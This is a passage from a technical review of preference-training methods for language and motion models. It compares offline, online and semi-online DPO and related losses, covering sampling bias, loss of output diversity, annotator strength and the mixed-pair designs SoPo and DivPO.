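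Tan and colleagues' argument about closely matched pairs predicts this shrinking gap, but the measurement does not isolate the effect of sampling. The gap would also shrink if the model got worse at distinguishing its better responses from its worse ones. The model still improved as the gap shrank, with its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rising from 10.99 per cent after the first round to 19.69 per cent after the fourth.

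Wang and colleagues then used the starting model's worst sample as the rejected response whenever it scored lower than the current model's worst. The win rate reached 29.06 per cent after four rounds. This suggests that small gaps slow learning, although the change also raised the number of candidates for the rejected response from seven to 14.

Small score gaps can't explain every case in which on-policy pairs do worse. *AIR* (2025) collected four responses from a Llama-based model and four from other models for each instruction, then selected pairs so that the score gaps had the same distribution for every source. Training on purely on-policy pairs still gave an average benchmark score about 1.2 points lower than training on pairs from the other models.

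### How rare correct answers disappear

None of these papers reports how many good responses online DPO never samples. Counting them requires knowing every good response to a prompt, which is feasible only in a small artificial problem. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) built one with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Each output has its own adjustable score, so they could follow every probability exactly.

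The policy was trained with GRPO, which reinforces every correct sample in a group equally, so a correct output that appears twice as often is reinforced twice as much in total. With $K$ samples per step, an output whose probability is far below $1/K$ usually doesn't appear. As the sampled correct outputs gain probability, it becomes even less likely to appear.

Lochab and colleagues ran 300 steps from each of three starting points, with five random seeds for each. The percentages below are shares of the total probability on correct outputs:

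| Starting shares of the three correct outputs | Which one dominated | Final entropy, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 57%, 29%, 14% | The first, in all five runs | about 16% |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | The first, in all five runs | about 32% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given, but every run collapsed |

An entropy of 16 per cent means that a single output held roughly 96 per cent of the probability assigned to correct answers, and 32 per cent means it held roughly 90. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss of diversity. The runs with an even start show that chance differences in the first samples can set off the collapse.

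This experiment supports the mechanism behind sampling bias, but it does not test DPO. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO with no KL penalty, and any division of probability among the correct outputs satisfies that objective equally well. In DPO's ideal case, equally good responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, so DPO's objective counteracts the bias in a way that the experiment's objective does not.

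### Loss of variety with DPO

A test with real language models suggests that this counterforce can be too weak. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. For standard DPO, the chosen response was in a valid format and the rejected one was not. Because the labels depended only on format, any loss of variety in the answers was a side effect of training.

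They sampled 10,000 answers from each model and measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers. The table averages this over the three attributes. The last column multiplies the diversity by the number of valid answers to estimate how many distinct values each attribute had:

| Training | Diversity | Valid answers | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | about 1,100 |
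| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | about 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | about 850 |
| Offline, pairs chosen for diversity | 45.0% | 98.7% | about 4,400 |
| Online, pairs chosen for diversity | 54.1% | 99.8% | about 5,400 |

Offline DPO produced more distinct values than the untrained model, although its diversity ratio was slightly lower. The lower ratio is misleading because the untrained model gave fewer than half as many valid answers, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats, which raises its ratio. Online DPO produced fewer distinct values than the untrained model, even though it gave more than twice as many valid answers.

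The comparison between offline and online DPO is fairer, because nearly all the answers from both were valid, but the number of updates may have differed. Lanchantin and colleagues stopped each run based on its rate of valid answers, and suggest that offline training saturated much sooner because the task has only one prompt. Some of the extra narrowing in online DPO could therefore come from longer training.

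Their method, diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), keeps the DPO loss and changes only how it selects pairs. It samples and scores a pool of responses, then takes one group near the top score and another near the bottom. The chosen response is the most unusual member of the top group, and the rejected response is the most typical member of the bottom group. A response can count as unusual if its words are rare in the pool, the model gives it a low probability, or another language model judges it unusual. In the persona task, all valid answers have the same score, so the method mostly prefers rare valid answers to common ones. It also includes some pairs of valid and invalid answers to preserve the format.

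With these pairs, online training gave more variety than offline training. The difference was nine percentage points when rarity was defined by word frequency, as in the table, but less than one point when it was defined by the model's own probabilities. So sampling from the current policy doesn't have to narrow its output. If the labels favour rare answers, fresh samples show which answers have become common, and training can correct the imbalance.

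The gain in variety can come with some loss of quality. In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and all training was offline. One DivPO setting produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, but its reward-model score was 6.4 per cent lower. This DivPO model still scored higher than the original Llama model on both measures. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 distinct words and had the same average score.

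Counting distinct outputs can also make preference training look more harmful than it is, because some of the lost variety may be poor responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found that diversity fell most steeply at the DPO stage. It also cites work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models kept higher diversity among their high-quality outputs.

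## Training experiments that compare offline and online methods directly

Most direct comparisons favour online training, although Sun and colleagues found several models that learned less from their own samples than from fixed pairs. It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from fresh samples, because online runs often also use more labels or a stronger annotator.

### The same losses on fixed and fresh pairs

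In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared offline and online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of Google's model. Both versions of each method used the same starting model, prompts, batch size and learning rate. People had labelled the fixed pairs used in offline training, while the much larger PaLM 2-L labelled the fresh pairs used in online training.

Google's Gemini Pro judged TL;DR summaries from each method against those from the starting model. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000. Each update used 128 pairs, so if the offline run used the same 92,000 pairs as Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, it had gone through them almost five times before the drop. Memorising repeated pairs may have contributed to the decline.

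Guo and colleagues then selected the best version of each model and asked people to compare the responses. The raters also scored quality from 1 to 5:

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
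| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 54 to 99 comparisons per row. The smallest whole numbers that fit the first row are 58 wins and 7 losses, and even those would leave little doubt about which summaries the raters preferred.

The model trained with online DPO also wrote longer responses, which raters often favour. Its summaries still scored higher than others of similar length. On the helpfulness task, telling the annotator to prefer short answers cut the model's average response from about 120 tokens to 90 and its score from 4.08 to 3.72, still above offline DPO's 3.44. At about 40 tokens, the score was 3.26, below offline DPO's.

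The choice of annotator had a larger effect. On the summaries, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.1 per cent of Gemini Pro's comparisons when PaLM 2-L labelled the fresh pairs, but in only 46.7 per cent with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 35.8 per cent with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters scored the PaLM 2-XS version 3.41, close to offline DPO's 3.46. So fresh pairs labelled by a small model were at best about as useful as old pairs labelled by people. Online DPO did better on the helpfulness task, where a PaLM 2-S policy trained with labels from the weaker PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59.4 per cent of the time.

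In another test, Guo and colleagues kept online sampling but replaced PaLM 2-L's direct judgements with the reward model from a reinforcement learning baseline that used PaLM 2-L for feedback. This version won less than 30 per cent of comparisons with the original online DPO. Much of online DPO's benefit apparently came from having a strong annotator judge the new responses directly.

### Equal labels and equal KL divergence

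In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in labels by relabelling four datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which stood in for human judgement. The datasets were summaries, helpful dialogues, harmless dialogues and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

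The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels with the IPO loss. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on the same labels, then used it to judge the policy's new responses. The online run therefore had no additional information about the large model's preferences. Swamy and colleagues later used a similar design for DPO.

The large model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy. Tang and colleagues compared the win rates of checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so a method couldn't look better just because it had moved further. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for offline training, but only one setting for online training, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

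Win rates rose and then fell with both methods, but the online method generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The peaks differed more on summaries and helpful dialogues than on the other two datasets. The evaluation prompts came from the training set, so these results do not show how either method does on new prompts.

### Rival explanations of the gap

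Tang and colleagues first tested whether online training performs better because its data include a wider range of responses. They saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from rounding errors, because both policies start from the same model and make the same updates. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the original fixed dataset. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavy shuffling did.

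Coverage alone can't explain the gap, since the shuffled run used exactly the same responses as the online run. The order also matters, because in an online run the policy trains on each pair when it is likely to generate those responses. Chat Arena may be an exception, since offline training on the shuffled data came much closer to online training there.

Tang and colleagues next tested the effect of response quality. They had a finished online policy with a high win rate write both responses in every pair, and the large model then labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. IPO trains the policy to distinguish the better of two good responses, but does not directly train it to write like either of them.

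Tang and colleagues see a conflict with theory here, because IPO's ideal solution maximises the win rate against the policy that generated the data. But IPO also penalises distance from the starting model, so its solution may not beat that policy if the policy is far from the starting model.

A third possibility was that the separate preference model is better at evaluating responses. It was more accurate than the policies' implicit rewards, both on the fixed pairs and on pairs from an online run. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that separate reward models predict preferences better.

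Improving a policy's ability to rank responses did not improve the responses it generated. Among the offline policies, accuracy in ranking the fixed pairs had little correlation with win rate. The online policies ranked those pairs correctly no more than about half the time, yet generated better responses than the offline policies. No policy ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

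Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but offline training did as well or slightly better on Chat Arena.

With this loss, which only imitates the winning responses, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The squeezing effect may be one reason. Random order makes DPO push down more responses that the policy already rarely gives, but this loss does not push any response down directly, so the order should matter less.

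Tang and colleagues last tested the hypothesis that larger policies would close the gap, using policies with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, offline training on shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew, while training on the original fixed pairs caught up more slowly. They could not tell whether the remaining gap would disappear. Because their compute was limited, they also trained the larger policies with smaller batches and fewer steps.

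Tang and colleagues also compared several fixed datasets. One paired responses from the starting model with responses from an online policy after 800 updates. Another paired responses from that 800-update policy with responses from the same run after 4,000 updates. Both contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one, but the dataset that included the starting model's responses worked better. The original datasets were also hard to beat, and their responses resemble the starting model's because supervised training had taught it to imitate them.

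Offline training thus worked best on responses that the policy was likely to give when training began. Online training keeps sampling responses that are likely under the current policy. This bias toward likely responses makes online DPO miss rare good ones, but it may also help the model learn from each comparison.

### Fresh samples and the push against rejected responses

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, separates the benefit of fresh samples from that of DPO's push against rejected responses, which they call a negative gradient.

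The experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers could control where the best responses lay. In one language-model task, shorter responses earned a higher reward, so the best ones were unlikely under the reference policy. In another, the best responses had the dataset's average length of 203 tokens, which the reference policy already produced often. A third task also rewarded short responses but trained the reward model on data with an unusual length distribution.

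Tajwar and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied how many responses they collected before sampling from the updated policy. In both tasks that rewarded short responses, smaller, more frequent batches led to higher rewards in fewer updates. Batch size made little difference when the best responses had average length. In a more realistic test on the AlpacaFarm dataset with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, two other algorithms also produced higher rewards when the responses came from a more recent version of the policy.

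Reusing samples can reduce the need for new ones. A method that imitates the best of several samples did better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more updates hurt its performance. PPO did about equally well with one update or eight. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's mechanism for ignoring samples that have become too different from the current policy's.

The experiments tested the effect of DPO's push against rejected responses by comparing offline DPO with supervised training on the chosen responses alone. DPO did better on both short-response tasks and tied on the average-length task. It also gained more reward on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, where the policy was the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

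Finally, they ran DPO on-policy, which combines fresh samples with the push away from rejected responses. On both short-response tasks, on-policy DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, PPO or online imitation. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well. So fresh samples and the push each help, and they help more together, but mainly when the policy has to move far from where it started.

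In the length tasks, the policy can improve gradually. A 150-token response beats a 200-token one, so training can move towards short responses before the policy ever produces a very short one. This doesn't contradict the theorems in which on-policy sampling fails because good responses are too rare. Gradual improvement would not be possible in a task where only a rare response earns any reward. Length is much easier to learn than most human preferences, so these results are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the benefit in practice.

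### How often the sampling model needs refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model that generates responses has to match the policy at every update, because online training would be more efficient if it didn't. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared offline DPO, semi-online DPO (which periodically refreshes the generating model), fully online DPO and GRPO.

For mathematics, a program checked the answers to problems from the NuminaMath dataset. For instruction following, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The offline, semi-online and online DPO runs used the same annotator, learning rate, batch size and $\beta$ within each task.

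The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. (One of the paper's tables appears to have two column headings in the wrong order, so the instruction-following figures follow the order in another of its tables.)

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
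| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Refresh every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On math problems, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing every update. The standard errors are about 1.1 to 1.6 points for Math500 and 0.4 to 0.6 for NuminaMath, so the differences among the semi-online and online runs could be noise. Offline DPO was clearly worse than all of them, improving the starting model's Math500 accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO.

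The instruction-following results are less uniform. Refreshing the sampling model every ten updates did about as well as full online training on AlpacaEval, but scored more than seven points lower on Arena-Hard. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the Arena-Hard scores were nearly equal, at 59.4 and 60.1. Training with a refresh every 100 updates was too unstable to use. The sampling model can lag behind the policy, but how far it can lag depends on the task and the training settings.

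These results suggest that developers may not need to refresh the sampling model at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues note that *BPO* (2024) had already found a case where semi-online DPO could outperform fully online DPO, when the reference policy was refreshed more often.

The mathematics comparison has a confound. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the reference policy along with the sampling model in the semi-online and online runs, but kept the starting model as the reference in the offline run. A moving reference weakens the penalty for leaving the starting model, so some of the gap may come from the weaker penalty rather than from fresh samples. They refreshed the reference because online training with a fixed one was more likely to collapse into very short answers. Offline DPO still did much worse in the instruction-following runs, where every method used a fixed reference.

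Online DPO on the conversation prompts alone improved instruction following but reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on conversation and maths prompts together raised it to 57.3 per cent, with scores of 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues ran these tests only with online DPO, so the results don't show whether offline training would have reduced maths accuracy less.

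### New rounds compared with repeated passes

Kim and colleagues tested in 2026 whether on-policy DPO keeps improving over several rounds, as their theorem predicts. For TL;DR summaries, they trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences labeled by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. In each of five rounds, the current policy generated two summaries for every prompt and was then trained on the new pairs. The offline baseline made five passes over the pairs from the first round.

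This baseline is stricter than Guo and colleagues' comparison because the same annotator labels both sets of pairs and the offline pairs come from the starting model. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, on-policy DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and began to get worse after the first pass. These results are averages over five training runs per method.

The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model called ArmoRM, with $\beta = 0.05$. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

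| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

The first on-policy round is nearly the same as the first pass of offline training, because the starting model writes the responses in both. If the offline run here also used the starting model's responses, its two further passes added roughly 1.4 points, while two rounds of new pairs added 5.6. This estimate is rough because the learning-rate schedules may differ. The final gap of 4.2 points is also less certain than the repeated summarisation result, because a win rate near 45 per cent on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

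Neither method had a clear advantage across six tests of general ability. On-policy DPO was slightly better on school mathematics and two tests of common-sense reasoning, while offline DPO was better on science questions and a test of truthfulness. The two were practically equal on the sixth, a test of general knowledge. Fresh pairs thus mainly improved the kind of response quality that the annotator had rewarded.

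Kim and colleagues also tested their warning against using the previous policy as the reference. REBEL, which does this, reached a win rate of 43.8 per cent after three rounds but fell to 42.9 after five. Their corrected version, which subtracts the reward the policy has already learned, kept rising, to 44.1. They predicted this pattern, but the differences are small. REBEL's penalty strength also changed over the first three rounds, so the decline alone is weak evidence for the theory.

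### More labels, stronger annotators and similar judges

In Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the on-policy run received five times as many labelled pairs as the offline run. A fairer offline baseline would generate new responses from the starting model in every round and use the same annotator to label them. Both methods would then train on the same number of new pairs, and the only difference would be which model generated them.

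The same problem may affect Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following experiment. Its 1,500 updates are 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. If the offline run reused its first set of responses, it trained on the same pairs dozens of times while the online run kept getting new ones. The comparison is much fairer if the frozen copy of the starting model generated new responses on each pass. The mathematics experiment had more than 250,000 problems, so repetition is less likely to explain the gap between its offline and online results.

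Tang and colleagues' shuffled data provide the best control for the number of labels. The shuffled and online runs used the same pairs and labels, yet the online run usually did better with IPO. More labels therefore can't fully explain online training's advantage, although they may explain much of it in other studies.

The strength of the annotator is a separate concern. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that much of the apparent benefit of training on AI feedback came from using an annotator stronger than the model that wrote the supervised training data. When GPT-4 wrote the supervised training data as well, supervised training alone beat existing methods that used AI feedback. The gains from AI feedback also varied considerably with the base model, the annotator and the method of evaluation.

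Guo and colleagues' main results may partly reflect a stronger annotator rather than fresh samples, because PaLM 2-L, which was much larger than the policy, labelled the online pairs, while people labelled the offline pairs. An offline run with PaLM 2-L's labels on the old pairs would help separate the two effects. The later comparisons by Lanchantin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because each used the same annotator for both methods.

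A comparison can also favour online training if the annotator resembles the judge, because an online policy has more opportunity to learn the annotator's particular preferences, which the judge may share. Guo and colleagues used a PaLM 2 annotator and a Gemini judge, both from Google, but the human ratings also favoured online DPO. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the large model supplied the original labels and judged the results. Both methods learned from those labels, so this did not obviously favour either, but the results show only how well each method matched that model's preferences.

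The size of the measured benefit can also depend on the judge. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO raised the score of Lanchantin and colleagues' model by 26 points with an older GPT-4 as the judge, but by only 7 with GPT-4o. Online DPO raised it by 56 and 31 points, respectively. Online DPO scored higher with both judges, so the finding that it works better is more reliable than the estimates of how much better.

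### The case for offline training

Offline DPO takes less compute and is easier to run. Once the preference pairs exist, training needs only the policy and the reference model, and a developer can try many settings on the same dataset. Online training also needs a sampling model and an annotator that can label responses as fast as the model generates them. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another eight for inference in most of their experiments.

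Labels are the larger obstacle if people have to provide them. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates to visibly change a model's behaviour, or 256,000 comparisons at 128 pairs per update. At 30 seconds each, these would take people more than 2,100 hours. An AI annotator makes this many comparisons practical, but the policy then learns the annotator's preferences.

Tajwar and colleagues report that on-policy DPO could compare well with offline DPO in the training time needed to reach a given quality, because offline training may never reach as good a solution. Semi-online training makes sampling more efficient.

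A better offline loss might reduce the need for fresh samples. *Explicit Preference Optimization*, by Hu, Kong and colleagues, acknowledges evidence that online learning often works better, but argues that offline methods still deserve study, especially with losses that go beyond DPO's. Its main criticism of DPO and IPO is that they can make a policy worse where it is already good.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A four times as often as B, and annotators prefer A four times out of five. If the aim is to match these proportions, the policy should not change. But DPO's margin is zero at the reference policy, which means a predicted preference of 50 per cent, so training increases the margin until the prediction reaches 80 per cent. At $\beta = 0.1$, this would make A about four million times as probable as B. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a broad class of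 losses based on such margins cannot improve the policy on prompts where it is poor without worsening it on prompts where it is already ideal.

Their alternative, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), compares probabilities directly. The policy's predicted preference for A over B is

$$p_\theta(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(A)+\pi_\theta(B)}.$$

One version of EXPO trains this prediction towards a weighted average of the reference policy's prediction and the annotators' preference. For a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

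$$\Big(p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l) - \big[\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \succ y_l) + 1-\lambda\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the reference predicts 50 per cent, annotators prefer A 80 per cent of the time and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best prediction is 65 per cent. If the reference already predicts 80 per cent, the best prediction remains 80 per cent for any $\lambda$.

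Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. EXPO treats a policy as ideal when its probabilities match people's preferences, so an ideal policy would sometimes give the less popular response. That makes sense for matters of taste, but not when one answer is correct and the other isn't. If four in five annotators preferred the correct answer, the policy would still give the incorrect one a fifth of the time.

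In tests with a few artificial responses, EXPO recovered the intended probabilities, while DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on one response when the penalty was weak. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews, and EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

These comparisons involve only offline losses, so they don't show how much of the gap between offline and online training EXPO could close. The version above depends only on the ratio between the two compared responses, so like DPO, it doesn't constrain the probability of other responses. Another version does, by adding a penalty based on the reference policy's responses. Guo and colleagues found that online training did better with three different losses, and Tang and colleagues found the same even with simple imitation on two of three datasets, which suggests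 that changing the loss may not be enough. A direct test would run EXPO and online DPO from the same starting model, with the same annotator and the same number of labels.

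## Experiments that combine fixed and fresh data

A developer can build preference pairs by taking the chosen response from a fixed dataset and the rejected one from the current policy, so that good examples are always present and the bad examples change as the model does. In tests on human movement, a refined version of this design did better than either source alone. A simpler version brought no clear benefit in a language-model test, probably because fresh rejected responses make DPO behave much like supervised training.

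### How SoPo builds a pair

Tan and colleagues call their version semi-online preference optimisation (SoPo). For each written description of a motion, training takes five steps:

1. Take the motion that the dataset pairs with the description. This is the chosen example, $y_w$.
2. Sample $K$ motions from the current policy. The experiments use two or four.
3. Score the samples with a reward model and take the lowest-scoring one, $y_l$, as the rejected example.
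4. If its score is below a threshold $\tau$, train on the pair. Otherwise even the worst sample is good enough, so drop it and only raise the probability of the chosen motion.
5. Give the chosen motion more weight if it is unlike the samples.

With $h(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma\big(\beta_w h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)\big) & \text{if } r(x,y_l) < \tau,\\[2pt] -\log\sigma\big(\beta_w h(y_w)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \beta_w = \beta\,(C - S).$$

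$S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the chosen motion and any sample, and $C$ is a constant, usually 2. When $C = 2$, a similarity of 0.9 gives the chosen motion a weight of $1.1\beta$, and 0.2 gives it $1.8\beta$.

Most motion generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a motion is hard to compute, so Tan and colleagues replace each log-ratio with a comparison of how accurately the policy and the reference model predict noise added to the motion.

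In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose that A is the dataset's chosen response and that the policy now samples C almost every time. Almost every SoPo pair then has A as chosen and C as rejected, so training moves probability back to A. Offline DPO never compares A with C, and online DPO does so in only about 2 pairs in 100. But SoPo assumes that A is the better response. If C is better, the threshold can keep training from lowering C's probability, but no training step raises it.

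The extra weight also changes which policies the loss permits. In ordinary DPO, a factor common to both responses' probabilities cancels, but it doesn't if $\beta_w$ is larger than $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_w = 0.2$, the loss on the comparison of A with B is 0.21 under the A-heavy policy and 0.31 under the C-heavy one, whereas DPO gives 0.224 for both. However, the normalising constant doesn't cancel either, so this loss no longer follows from the RLHF problem.

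### Results on human motion

Tan and colleagues tested SoPo mainly on HumanML3D, a dataset of 14,616 motions with three descriptions each. The dataset has no preference labels, so they used its motions as the chosen examples. For the reward model, they used TMR, which was built to retrieve motions that match a text.

The main measure of how well a motion fits its description is top-1 retrieval precision: how often the correct description ranks first when a separate model compares the motion with several. Starting from an improved version of a model called MLD, precision was 0.504 before training, 0.514 after online DPO, 0.517 after a plain combination of offline and online DPO, and 0.528 after SoPo. The table gives two further measures, for which lower is better. FID measures how far the generated motions as a group lie from real ones. (Some column headings in the paper's ablation tables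 are in the wrong order, so these figures follow the order that matches its main results.)

| Training | Distance between motion and text | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.052 | 0.450 |
| Offline DPO | 3.080 | 0.470 |
| Online DPO | 3.010 | 0.410 |
| Plain combination | 2.985 | 0.340 |
| SoPo | 2.939 | 0.174 |

Offline DPO made the model slightly worse on both FID and precision, and SoPo improved both the most. Combining fixed and fresh data without SoPo's refinements accounts for about 40 per cent of the total fall in FID. This simpler combination raised precision by only 0.003 over online DPO, little more than the uncertainty of 0.002 that Tan and colleagues report for the starting model.

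These measures favour SoPo in two ways. First, FID is lower when generated motions are more similar to real ones, and SoPo trains on real motions from the same dataset at every step. Further supervised training on those motions might also have lowered FID, but the paper has no such baseline. Second, precision and the reward model both measure how well a motion matches a text, so they may share errors. Real motions have a precision of only 0.511, below both online DPO and SoPo, so a score above that level doesn't necessarily mean a better motion.

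Human judgements provide some independent evidence. Annotators checked whether generated motions followed directions such as "left" and "right". The test used 100 descriptions, with five motions for each. SoPo improved on the original model, which often got these directions wrong.

SoPo also improved two models on KIT-ML, a second motion dataset. With the older MLD model on HumanML3D, MoDiPO had a better FID than SoPo (0.276 to 0.303, versus 0.374), but SoPo's motions matched their descriptions better.

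In a test with the image generator FLUX, SoPo scored highest on all five measures of image quality, and offline DPO beat online DPO on four of them. The fixed image pairs came from FLUX, so they were close to what the policy already produced. This may be why offline DPO did better here than on motions.

### How much the threshold contributes

An earlier manuscript, *SoPo Text to Motion Generation Using Semi Online Preference Optimization*, reports what happened when Tan and colleagues added the threshold and the extra weight separately. They used a fast version of another motion model, MDM, which had a precision of 0.455 and an FID of 0.534 before training. Every run paired the dataset's motion with the worst of several samples:

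| Threshold | Extra weight | Top-1 precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.460 | 0.495 |
| No | Yes | 0.460 | 0.486 |
| Yes | No | 0.473 | 0.556 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.479 | 0.480 |

The basic pairing raised precision by only 0.005. The threshold added 0.013 without the extra weight and 0.019 with it. The weight had no effect on precision without the threshold. The reported uncertainty is about 0.006 for precision and 0.05 for FID. The threshold's effect on precision is therefore fairly clear, but most of the differences in FID could be noise.

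Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the threshold, which keeps good samples from counting as bad ones. But whenever the threshold drops a sample, the model trains on the chosen motion alone, which is close to supervised training. A lower threshold makes this happen more often, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.60 lowered precision from 0.479 to 0.461. The lower value is almost the same as without a threshold, which makes sense because a high threshold drops few samples. FID improved over the same range, from 0.480 to 0.399, so the best threshold depends on the measure. Sampling four motions instead of two made little difference to precision.

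### Why fresh rejected responses make DPO resemble supervised training

Theorem 4.5 of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* covers the simplest mixed pair, in which the chosen response comes from a fixed distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected response is a single sample from the policy. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half. The average push on the rejected responses is then proportional to

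$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Pushing down every response in proportion to how often the policy gives it has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. Only the push towards the chosen responses remains, and this is the gradient of supervised training. Including the next term of the expansion gives, for small $\beta$,

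$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The fresh samples therefore contribute a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which the offline loss lacks.

The approximation needs $\beta$ times the margin to be small. A small $\beta$ does not guarantee this, because it also allows larger margins. But the resemblance to supervised training doesn't depend on the approximation. If each response has its own parameter, setting the average gradient to zero gives

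$$\pi(y|x) \propto \big[\pi_w(y|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta}\big]^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the chosen responses' distribution and the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen responses have 91 per cent of the weight, so the policy comes close to imitating them.

With fixed rejected responses, the policy can go well beyond the chosen ones. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the paper's Theorem 4.3 gives the optimum as

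$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose responses are either good or poor, and good ones make up 60 per cent of the chosen responses but only 40 per cent of the reference policy's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and unlimited data, the share of good responses after training depends on the rejected ones:

| Rejected responses | Good responses after training |
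|---|---|
| None (supervised training) | 60% |
| One fresh sample | 58% |
| Worst of four fresh samples | 86% |
| Fixed samples from the reference policy | 99.95% |

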